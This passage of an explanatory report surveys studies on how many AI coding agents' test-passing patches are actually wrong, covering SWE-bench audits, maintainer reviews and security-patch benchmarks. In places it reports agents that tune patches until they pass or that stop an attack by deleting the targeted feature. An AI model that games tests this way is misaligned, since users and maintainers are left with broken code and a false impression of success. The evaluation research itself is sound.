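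The agents produced 518 passing patches in total, of which the maintainer considered only 184 (36%) valid. The best combination was GPT-5 with an agent the researchers designed for LLVM. It produced passing patches for 118 bugs, and 46 of these were valid. No combination of agent and model got above 42%.

One possible reason this is so much worse than on SWE-bench is that the agents had the example that triggered the bug and could test their patches against it up to 25 times, so they could keep adjusting a patch until it passed. Another is that the bug reports contained little or no explanation in ordinary language of what LLVM should do.

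The standard was also different, since a maintainer may reject a patch that works but fixes the problem clumsily. Zheng and colleagues mention that when LLVM's developers first submitted their own fixes for these bugs, reviewers accepted fewer than half without asking for corrections. Only one person judged the agents' patches, so nobody knows how often another maintainer would have disagreed.

### Newer models

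Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of the models released in late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Wu and colleagues searched the literature in October 2026 and listed results from four studies of coding agents. Of these, only Wang and colleagues had people judge agents' patches against the developers' fixes. The agents they studied solved between 53% and 62% of SWE-bench Verified, well below what current models solve.

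Two recent studies compare newer models' passing patches with the developers', but neither measures how many of the patches were wrong. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) covers 6,728 patches for SWE-bench Verified, including some by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and measures how many of the edits were needed to pass the tests. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares the size of Claude Opus 4.6's patches for 1,083 tasks with the size of the developers'.

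It's hard to guess how the rate has changed. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they also solve harder issues, where a passing patch is more likely to be wrong.

The recent studies that look at correctness are mostly about security holes. The basic test of a security patch is to repeat a known attack and see whether it still works. This test is weaker than SWE-bench's, because a patch can block the attack by disabling the feature under attack.

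In *CodeMechanic* (2026), the researchers read all 51 of their repair tool's patches that had stopped the attack. Seventeen were equivalent to the developers' fix. Another 17 were acceptable protection against the reported attack but didn't do everything the developers' fix did. The remaining 17 broke something the program was supposed to do.

*SecProbe* (2026) reports a lower rate. Two AI judges compared each agent's patch with the reference patch and scored it out of 100, and a security expert decided when their scores differed by more than 20 points. The expert found that eight of the 100 patches that had passed the tests were incomplete. The real number could be higher, because the expert never saw patches on which the judges agreed, and both judges may sometimes have been wrong.

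*PatchBench* (2026) adds a check that the patched program still gives the right results on harmless inputs. Without this check, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 9.4 points higher, and other agents would have scored 4.7 to 11.3 points higher.

There is also some evidence that the problem persists as models improve. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) counts patches that stop the attack but fail the developers' own test. There were 38 from Claude Sonnet 4.0, 41 from Sonnet 4.5 and 33 from the newer Opus 4.7, a small drop from the oldest model to the newest. Some of these may be good patches that failed an overly specific test.

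## How many accepted patches fail when the tests are strengthened?

PatchDiff generates new tests for each agent's patch. Researchers can also write extra tests once for each bug and run them on every patch that passed the original tests. The developer patch usually serves as the oracle.

Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, adding tests can lower the number that pass but cannot raise it. Unfair tests can lower it too, so a drop in an agent's score shows that its patches were wrong only if the new tests check what a correct patch has to do.

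### Random tests for Java patches

Ye and colleagues, whose generated tests overturned ten "correct" verdicts, also ran such tests on the 381 Java patches that researchers had labeled as overfitting. They made the tests like this:

1. They applied the developer patch for each bug and ran two test generators on the result. Randoop tries calls at random, while EvoSuite evolves its tests to reach as many branches of the code as possible.
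2. The generators recorded what the program returned, or what error it raised, and wrote this into the tests as the expected behavior.
3. The researchers repeated this 30 times per bug with different random seeds.
4. They ran every test three times on the developers' version and discarded any that failed.

The remaining tests, about 4.5 million, rejected 274 of the 381 patches (72%). EvoSuite's tests caught 248 of them and Randoop's caught 118. DiffTGen, an earlier tool that compares only output values, caught 143. Ye and colleagues' tests did better partly because they also fail when a patch raises an unexpected error or runs out of memory.

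The method's success depends on the test generators. Test suites that exposed a wrong patch covered 84% of the relevant code on average, compared with 51% for those that exposed none. In Closure, a JavaScript compiler that needs complicated data structures as input, the generated tests caught only nine of 37 wrong patches.

Ye and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 2.3%, or six of the 257 patches labeled correct. If we exclude the 160 patches identical to the developer's and the ten that were actually wrong, the rate is six in 87, or about 7%. That is a better estimate of how often the method flags a correct patch written differently from the developer's.

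Generating and running the tests took about 280 hours of computing, but other researchers can reuse them. Existing tests from an earlier study caught 219 of the 381 wrong patches.

### UTBoost

Wang and colleagues tried Pynguin and found that random generators have trouble with projects like those in SWE-bench. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write the tests instead. The model gets the issue, the developers' tests and an outline of the project. It picks the files where new tests belong, then the functions or classes, then the lines, and finally writes the tests and any imports they need. It makes 61 attempts per task, most with a high randomness setting so that the tests vary.

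UTBoost flags a task if the developer patch and an agent's patch get different results on a new test. Two of the researchers then examined each flagged case and decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

One flagged task comes from the plotting library seaborn. A function that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values had to cope with missing data. Here is the difference between the two patches, slightly simplified:

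```python
# Developers: drop a row if either value is missing
data = data.dropna(subset=["x", "y"])

# Agent: drop missing values from each column separately
x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("x and y must have the same number of values")
```

The developers' test removes *x* and *y* from the same rows, so the agent's two columns stay the same length. UTBoost's test removes a single *x*, and the agent's patch raises an error.

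Yu, Zhu and colleagues tested agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler tasks that partly overlaps with it:

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Accepted patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Rejected by the new tests | 170 (28%) | 92 (16%) |
| Rejected after a repair to the scoring software | 64 | 79 |
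| Rejected for either reason | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed rank | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Many of the 345 wrongly accepted patches were found without the new tests. SWE-bench's software reads test results from a text log. Some Django tests print a description on a second line, and the software mistook the description for the test's name. It misread at least one test in 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and missed some failures. As with GenProg's test scripts, part of the problem was that nobody had checked how the tests were run.

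The effect on scores was small. Amazon's agent had led the Verified leaderboard with 55%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%. Seven of Amazon's accepted patches and three of devlo's failed the strengthened tests, which left the two agents tied at 53.6%.

### How SWE-ABS writes harder tests

Two of UTBoost's developers also worked on SWE-ABS, which rejects far more patches. UTBoost's model doesn't see the developer patch when it writes tests. In SWE-ABS, Yu, Cao and colleagues give the patch to the model, GPT-5, from the start:

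1. GPT-5 gets the issue, the developer patch and the developers' tests, and writes further tests for unusual cases.
2. It then checks its tests for anything that only the developer patch would satisfy, such as an order that the issue doesn't ask for, and loosens them. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, its first test required an error message to match word for word. The revised test looks only for the column names and a few key words.
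3. A program-slicing tool finds the code that matters to the patch. Starting from the changed lines, it follows each variable back to the lines that set it and forward to the lines that use it, without leaving the function or class.
4. A coverage tool lists which of these lines the tests never run, and GPT-5 adds tests that run them.
5. GPT-5 writes up to two deliberately wrong patches, called mutants, for each task. A mutant has to concern the issue and still pass the developers' tests.
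6. Three language-model judges vote on whether each mutant is relevant and whether it really behaves differently from the developer patch. GPT-5 sometimes describes a bug that it hasn't introduced, and one of its mutants differed from the developer patch only by a missing comment. When the researchers labeled 100 mutants by hand, they agreed with the judges on 98.
7. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test that it fails. If a mutant that is equivalent to the developer patch fails, then a test is too strict and GPT-5 loosens it.

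Another Astropy task shows what the mutants are for. Astropy reads a file format in which the word "NO" marks a missing value, and the issue asked it to accept any mixture of capitals and small letters:

```python
if v.upper() == "NO":          # developer patch
if v == "NO" or v == "no":     # mutant
```

The mutant rejects "No". It passed the existing tests because they used only "NO" and "no". Those tests already ran this line, so a coverage tool would not have revealed the missing case.

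Yu, Cao and colleagues measured each stage's contribution by counting the tasks in which the new tests rejected at least one accepted patch. The initial tests did so in 190 of the 500 tasks. Slicing and coverage raised the count only to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Most of the gain over UTBoost thus comes from asking a newer model for more tests and showing it the developer patch. The whole process costs about $2.50 per task.

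### A fifth of the accepted patches fail

The top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025 had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the strengthened tests, while 105 failed UTBoost's tests.

With the strengthened tests, the agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The top agent, TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. All 30 agents changed rank, but only 8.4 points had separated first from last, so small differences in how much each score fell could change the order.

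Yu, Cao and colleagues also rescored 29 model configurations that used the same simple agent, which can only run shell commands. This makes the models easier to compare. Here are four of them, with the share of each model's accepted patches that the new tests rejected:

| Model | Original score | New score | Accepted patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 24% |
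| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o, but the share of its passing patches that failed the new tests was only slightly lower. This share ranged from 21% to 34% across all 29 configurations, and from 21% to 24% among the four highest-scoring ones. Stronger models also pass harder tasks, which may offset most of their gain in accuracy.

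Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by the kind of mistake. The counts in their paper differ from those that Yu, Cao and colleagues gave in slides for a 2026 conference talk:

| Mistake | Paper | Slides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 | 46 | A Django button should appear for users who may add records. The patch also requires permission to change them. |
| Incomplete fix | 35 | 29 | Operations on a custom kind of SymPy permutation should return the same kind. The patch fixes only some of them. |
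| Wrong type of data | 7 | 13 | A patch passes on a database password without converting it to text. |
| Boundary case | 7 | 12 | The documentation tool Sphinx prints `A[()]` as `A[]`, which isn't valid Python. |
| Other | 4 | 0 | |

The categories overlap, so the exact numbers mean little. In both versions, most of the rejected patches either take the wrong approach or fix only part of the problem.

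The researchers applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro to see whether a harder benchmark has better tests. The new tests rejected at least one accepted patch in 97 of them (65%), compared with 251 of 500 (50%) for SWE-Bench Verified. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable. The Pro sample includes only tasks that some agent had solved, while the 500 tasks in Verified include some with no accepted patch to reject. But Verified had patches from 30 agents and Pro from only 13, so the new tests had more chances to reject a patch on Verified. Still, the results don't suggest that Pro's tests are stronger, even though its tasks are much harder, with the best agent having solved only 46% of them.

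### Were the new tests fair?

Some of the new tests required details that only the developer patch had, despite the steps meant to prevent this. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found such tests for 53 of them.

In one of them, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display a parameter made of raw bytes. The developers switched to a safer display function and set it to shorten the text to 42 characters. The new tests required the text to be no longer than 42 characters, although the issue didn't mention a limit and the function's default is 240. A patch that used the function with its default limit would stop the crash but fail the tests.

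The researchers revised or removed the faulty tests before calculating the results above. They report a false-negative rate of 10.6% (53 out of 500), but Wu and colleagues note that this is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. Nobody has measured the share of correct patches rejected. The 100 rejected patches don't provide it either, because the researchers were classifying mistakes and had no category for a correct patch that failed an unfair test.

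Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether reduces the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15% of the accepted patches. These tasks make up 11% of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections, even after the corrections. Agents may have made more mistakes on them, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

### A password stored as a number

The researchers' main example of a weak test, the Django task about database passwords, is open to question. The strengthened test uses a number as the password, and 25 accepted patches fail because they don't convert it to text, but the task may not have required that conversion.

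Django was passing the password to PostgreSQL's command-line program through a temporary file. In *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Bowring suggested using an environment variable instead, which would be simpler and more reliable. The request doesn't mention passwords that aren't text.

An agent might still have broken something that used to work. But the old Django code, which the developers removed in *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*, called `replace` on the password to deal with special characters. Numbers in Python have no such method, so a number would have caused an error there too:

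| | Password `"secret"` | Password `123456` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | works | error |
| Developer patch | works | works |
| The 25 rejected patches | work | error |

The 25 patches do what the issue asked and handle number passwords no worse than before. There is some case for the stricter test, since environment variables have to be text and a user could easily forget the quotation marks around a password made of digits. A careful programmer might allow for that by converting the password to text. The conversion is a sensible improvement, but calling a patch incorrect for leaving it out goes beyond what the issue asked.

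These patches are only about 1% of the rejections, but the researchers considered this test good, so their inspection may have missed other requirements that don't follow from the issue. In the Django sample from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 32 of 55 rejections may have relied on such requirements. If the same share applied to all 2,184 rejections, about 8% of accepted patches would clearly violate the issue, not 20%. Django may not be typical, so this only roughly indicates how much the answer depends on what counts as a requirement.

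The 20% isn't an upper limit either, since a patch can pass the strengthened tests and still be wrong. It is best read as the share of accepted patches that behave differently from the developers' patches in some way the researchers thought reasonable to test.

### Security patches that only stop the crash

A requirement is easier to defend when the reference patch has been cleaned up first. *PatchBench* assembled 213 security holes in C and C++ programs and inspected every reference patch by hand. It dropped tasks whose reference patch didn't fix the underlying cause, and removed changes unrelated to the security hole. It also chose cases where the mistake is in a different part of the code from the crash, so an agent can't find it just by reading the crash report.

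One bug that prompted this design was in mruby, a small version of Ruby. The mruby compiler is supposed to pack a call's arguments into an array when there are 15 or more, but in one situation it used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

The developers corrected the threshold. An agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value is an array. This stops the reported crash, but a similar call elsewhere still crashes. If the first argument is an array, the program treats it as the whole argument list and silently computes the wrong answer.

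To catch patches like this, the researchers tested the agents' work in several steps:

1. They used fuzzers, tools that generate large numbers of varied inputs, to produce variations on the original attack and a wider range of other inputs.
2. They ran each input on the vulnerable program and on the one with the reference patch. An input that crashed only the vulnerable program became an attack test. An input that crashed neither became a harmless test.
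3. They required the agent's version to survive all the attack tests and not to crash on any harmless one.
4. They compared the program's final output state on the harmless inputs with that of the reference version. To avoid false alarms, they ran the reference version three times and dropped any input whose result varied.
5. They ran the project's own tests, ignoring any that the reference version failed.

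Here are the results for four of the 11 agents and the average for all of them:

| Agent | Stops the original attack | Stops all the attacks | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

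The four agents look almost equally good when judged only by the original attack, but GPT-5 is well behind the newer models on the full set of checks. The gap between the first and last columns is probably wider than it would be for an ordinary sample, because the researchers picked security holes that tend to get superficial fixes.

Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original attack but failed later validation. In 41 of them, it added a narrow check near the crash that other attacks could get around. Some agents removed the affected feature instead, much as Kali did. One agent, Buttercup, stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library that analyzes network traffic, by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

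Without the comparison of output states, the agents would have scored 8.1 points higher on average. To check whether this comparison was fair, the researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, and none had properly fixed the security hole. They also reviewed the Codex patches that passed every check and found that 7.1% left part of the underlying cause in place.

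## Would the project's maintainers accept the patches?

A project's maintainers are the people who can merge a patch, or accept it into the official code. They know the code well and decide in practice what counts as a fix. But they also expect a patch to be readable and follow the project's conventions, so they may reject a patch that works.

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two of them work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

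### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR organized the reviews like this:

1. The researchers deleted any leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, as it stood when the issue was open.
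2. They mixed in 47 developer patches, a random half of those for the 95 issues. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.
3. They sent out the patches in batches that never contained the same issue twice. They later checked whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient after seeing an issue several times, and found no sign of it.
4. The maintainer read the patch on GitHub, as in an ordinary review, and either accepted it or requested changes. Anyone who requested changes had to give a main reason. Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

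In an ordinary review, maintainers also have continuous integration, which automatically runs the tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR couldn't keep it working on such old versions of the code, so the researchers told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. They also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

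Only one maintainer judged each patch, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would agree. The human-written patches serve as a check on the maintainers' judgments instead.

### Adjusting for the rejected human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them years earlier. They rated the average human patch 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of their objections were probably minor. METR treats 68% as the score that a perfect set of patches would get from these reviewers, and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it:

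adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore gets 50%. The automated scores stay the same, because every human patch passes the tests.

These rates are shares of all the issues attempted, and METR counts a patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. That assumption seems mostly right. The 31 failing patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues.

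On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. The two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If *A* is the automated score and *M* is the raw acceptance rate, then *A* − *M* = 34.9 and *A* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2, which gives:

| | Agents' patches | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 57.6% | 100% |
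| Maintainers accept | 22.7% | 68% |
| Maintainers accept, adjusted | 33.4% | 100% |

The maintainers thus rejected about 61% of the agents' test-passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted figure as "roughly half".

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, about half of the agents' test-passing patches would be mergeable, not 58%. Some of the human patches may also have had real faults, in which case the adjustment is too large. But the maintainers may have recognized some human patches as ones their project had merged, which would make the 68% too high and the adjustment too small.

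The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which METR's error margins don't include. The adjusted gap would be 16 points at the low end of that range (a 55% baseline) and 30 points at the high end (81%).

The gap between the agents' patches and the human ones remains when the standard is looser than acceptance. By a similar calculation, maintainers rated about 59% of the agents' test-passing patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, compared with 85% of the human patches.

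The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that maintainer's own.

METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model completes tasks of that length with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. These numbers are rough because most issues in SWE-bench Verified take a similar amount of time and METR had to extrapolate.

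### Is the gap growing?

If maintainers' acceptance rises more slowly than the automated score, the benchmark exaggerates how fast agents are improving. METR fitted straight lines to the five models' results and found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. But the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true difference could be zero.

The result also depends on which models and projects METR includes. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a margin of error of about 24 points. The gap grew for Sphinx and pytest but seemed to shrink for scikit-learn.

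The five results reveal little about a trend, because with so few points a single unusual model can tilt a fitted line and make its predictions worse. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* predicted each model's acceptance rate from the other four and found that a flat line predicted better than a rising one. It concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, which is a stronger claim than five results can support.

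The gap could also grow just because more patches pass the tests, even if those patches aren't getting worse. If maintainers always rejected 42% of test-passing patches, the gap would be 13 points for the oldest model, which passed the tests on about 32% of the issues, and 28 points for the newest, which passed on 66%. Over the roughly 15 months between the two models, the gap would grow by about 12 points a year, which is more than METR measured.

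### Unmergeable patches and incorrect patches

A patch can do exactly what it should and still be unacceptable to a maintainer. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example from a C++ project. The task was to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and then use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings are several lines long:

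```cpp
// What the maintainer wanted
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to the standard error stream, `std::cerr`. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the version that uses `LOG_WARNING` will write there. In FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, maintainers write the grading criteria for each task. The maintainer made this criterion a "blocker", so a patch that fails it scores zero, just as it would for giving wrong results.

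The difference was even clearer in an earlier and smaller METR study. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 harder tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. The human patches in this study changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later one. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's own staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and considered none of them mergeable. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and these were their faults:

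| Fault | Test-passing patches with it |
|---|---|
| Doesn't do what the task requires | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 3 of 4 |
| Fails formatting, style or type checks | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 of 4 |

All four patches were unmergeable, but METR found a fault in what the code did in only one.

One of the other three was for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji made up of several codes. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, and METR judged that it worked the same way as the developers' version. But it was longer than theirs, added unnecessary type checks and counted the characters with new code, although the library already had a function for that. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR thought a person could make it mergeable in 15 minutes.

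It isn't always clear whether a patch is wrong. In another patch, the agent wrote a function that applies an operation to each element of an array and then returns the array. The developers' version returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify which was right and the tests didn't check, so METR didn't count the difference as a fault.

In the 2026 study, METR sorted the maintainers' reasons for rejecting test-passing patches into three main groups, plus a small "other" category for undocumented ones:

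- **Core functionality.** The patch doesn't properly resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- **Breaking other code.** The patch damages something elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality.** The patch is too long, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Patches in the first two groups are incorrect if the maintainer was right. A patch rejected for code quality may be correct.

METR charts the reasons for rejection by model but doesn't give an overall share for each reason. According to METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 replaced many of the test failures with patches whose only recorded problem was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'.

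Others have drawn different lessons from the same chart. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul points out that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and says that judgments of code quality are partly opinion. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. Both can be true, since a patch may fail to fix the issue without breaking other code.

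The maintainers rejected about 61% of the test-passing patches, but not every rejection was necessarily for wrong behavior. If a fifth were, about 12% of the test-passing patches were incorrect, which is close to the low estimate from PatchDiff. If a third were, 20% were incorrect, the same as the share that failed SWE-ABS's stronger tests. If half were, 30% were incorrect. METR's "roughly half" doesn't contradict the lower estimates, because it includes patches rejected for any reason.

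Even an exact count of the reasons for rejection would give only an approximate error rate. The maintainers couldn't run the tests, so they may have accepted some incorrect patches and rejected others only for style. They may also have reported faults that weren't there. One way to check is to see how often they rejected the human patches for faulty behavior.

Rejections in real projects are even harder to interpret. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examines 8,106 proposed fixes from five coding agents. Many went unmerged because they failed tests or were incomplete, but others went unmerged for workflow or timing reasons unrelated to the code.

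### Maintainers also merge wrong patches

An accepted patch isn't necessarily correct either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tests agents' fixes for slow code, which are easy to check by measuring whether the program runs faster. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. For 17 of 28 fixes, the tests that came with them also passed on the old code, so passing them didn't show that the fix worked.

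Other mistakes show up only after a patch is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and compares them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of needing a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. If 10% of human changes needed one, for example, about 15% of the agents' would. When merged, the changes that later needed fixing looked much like the rest, so a more careful review might not have caught them.

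People's merged patches have faults too. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version of the benchmark, reviewers checked the merged patches before using them as reference solutions and often found unusual cases that the developers had missed. One patch contained a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the merged patch.

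### One attempt, without feedback

METR doesn't claim the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the patch. The human patches used as the baseline had already been through that process. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. In the earlier study, METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

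The issues were also old, so the maintainers may have judged the patches by newer standards. METR used only one agent program and covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, though the models' automated scores on those three were close to their scores on the whole benchmark.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks models are improving fast enough to close a gap of this size quickly, according to The Decoder. No one seems to have repeated METR's blind review with models from late 2026. On Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, so both still often fail to meet maintainers' criteria. But its tasks are larger than METR's, and a patch can score zero for wrong behavior as well as for poor design, so these scores don't show how many test-passing patches a maintainer would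 reject.

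## How do flawed benchmark tests distort the count of wrong patches?

METR compared the maintainers' verdicts with scores from the benchmark's tests. Those tests accept some wrong patches, which raises an agent's score, and reject some correct ones, which lowers it. So if 60% of an agent's patches pass, the share that are correct could be higher or lower.

### How the two errors combine

As before, let *c* be the share of patches that are correct, *t* the chance that the tests accept a correct patch, and *f* the chance that they accept a wrong one. Then:

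pass rate = *ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*

Take the earlier example of tests that accept 95% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. Here are the pass rates they would give to agents of different ability:

| Correct patches | Correct and pass | Wrong but pass | Pass rate | Error in the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 12% | 50% | 10 points too high |
| 60% | 57% | 8% | 65% | 5 points too high |
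| 80% | 76% | 4% | 80% | None |
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 95% | 5 points too low |

The same tests overstate the weaker agents' results and understate the best one's. A pass rate of 80% is exactly right, even though the tests give the wrong result for 8% of the patches, because they pass as many incorrect patches as they fail correct ones.

Anyone who knows *t* and *f* can work backwards from the pass rate:

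*c* = (pass rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For the agent with a 65% pass rate, this gives (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a program that looked for security holes in add-ons for AI agents. In a check on 200 add-ons, the program missed 11 of the 63 that had a hole and wrongly flagged eight of the other 137. These errors nearly canceled out, so the correction raised the estimated share of add-ons with holes only slightly, from 26.1% to 26.5%.

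*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are close together. If they were 60% and 40%, a two-point change in the pass rate would move the estimate by ten points. Applying *t* and *f* measured on one agent to another also assumes that they stay the same, which is doubtful if stronger agents make subtler mistakes.

Tests that reject correct patches also raise the share of passing patches that are wrong. If the tests accepted only half of the correct patches from the agent that is right 60% of the time, that share would rise from 12% to 21% (8 out of 38), even though the agent made the same mistakes.

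### Tasks that models often failed

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asks whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

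| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require particular details of the developers' code | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for something the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Part of it draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user wanted the diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared in their code. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import:

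```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention this name. If a patch has no function called `get_annotation` in that file, Python stops at this line with an error and runs none of the tests below it, so the patch would fail even if it drew perfect diagrams. SWE-bench's creators had tried to exclude tasks like this, but this one passed both their filter and the later human review.

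One example of a wide test comes from SymPy. A function for solving equations in modular arithmetic sometimes left out the solution 0, and the task describes only that bug. But the developers had fixed two other bugs in the same pull request, and their tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose to review tasks that a model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't review. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

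For the same reason, the audit can't show how often wrong patches pass. If a task's tests accept wrong patches, models will tend to pass that task, so it is unlikely to end up in a sample of failures.

The audit also counts tasks rather than patches, and an unfair test may reject a patch that was wrong anyway. In METR's small sample of failed patches, hardly any were valid.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents, without choosing tasks by their failures. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined the tests without knowing how often agents passed them. When an assertion looked too strict, an agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the developer patch on that point, to check whether the tests would reject it. The audit classified 1,091 tasks (48%) as having tests that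 reject valid solutions, and the two models agreed on 963 of these.

### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

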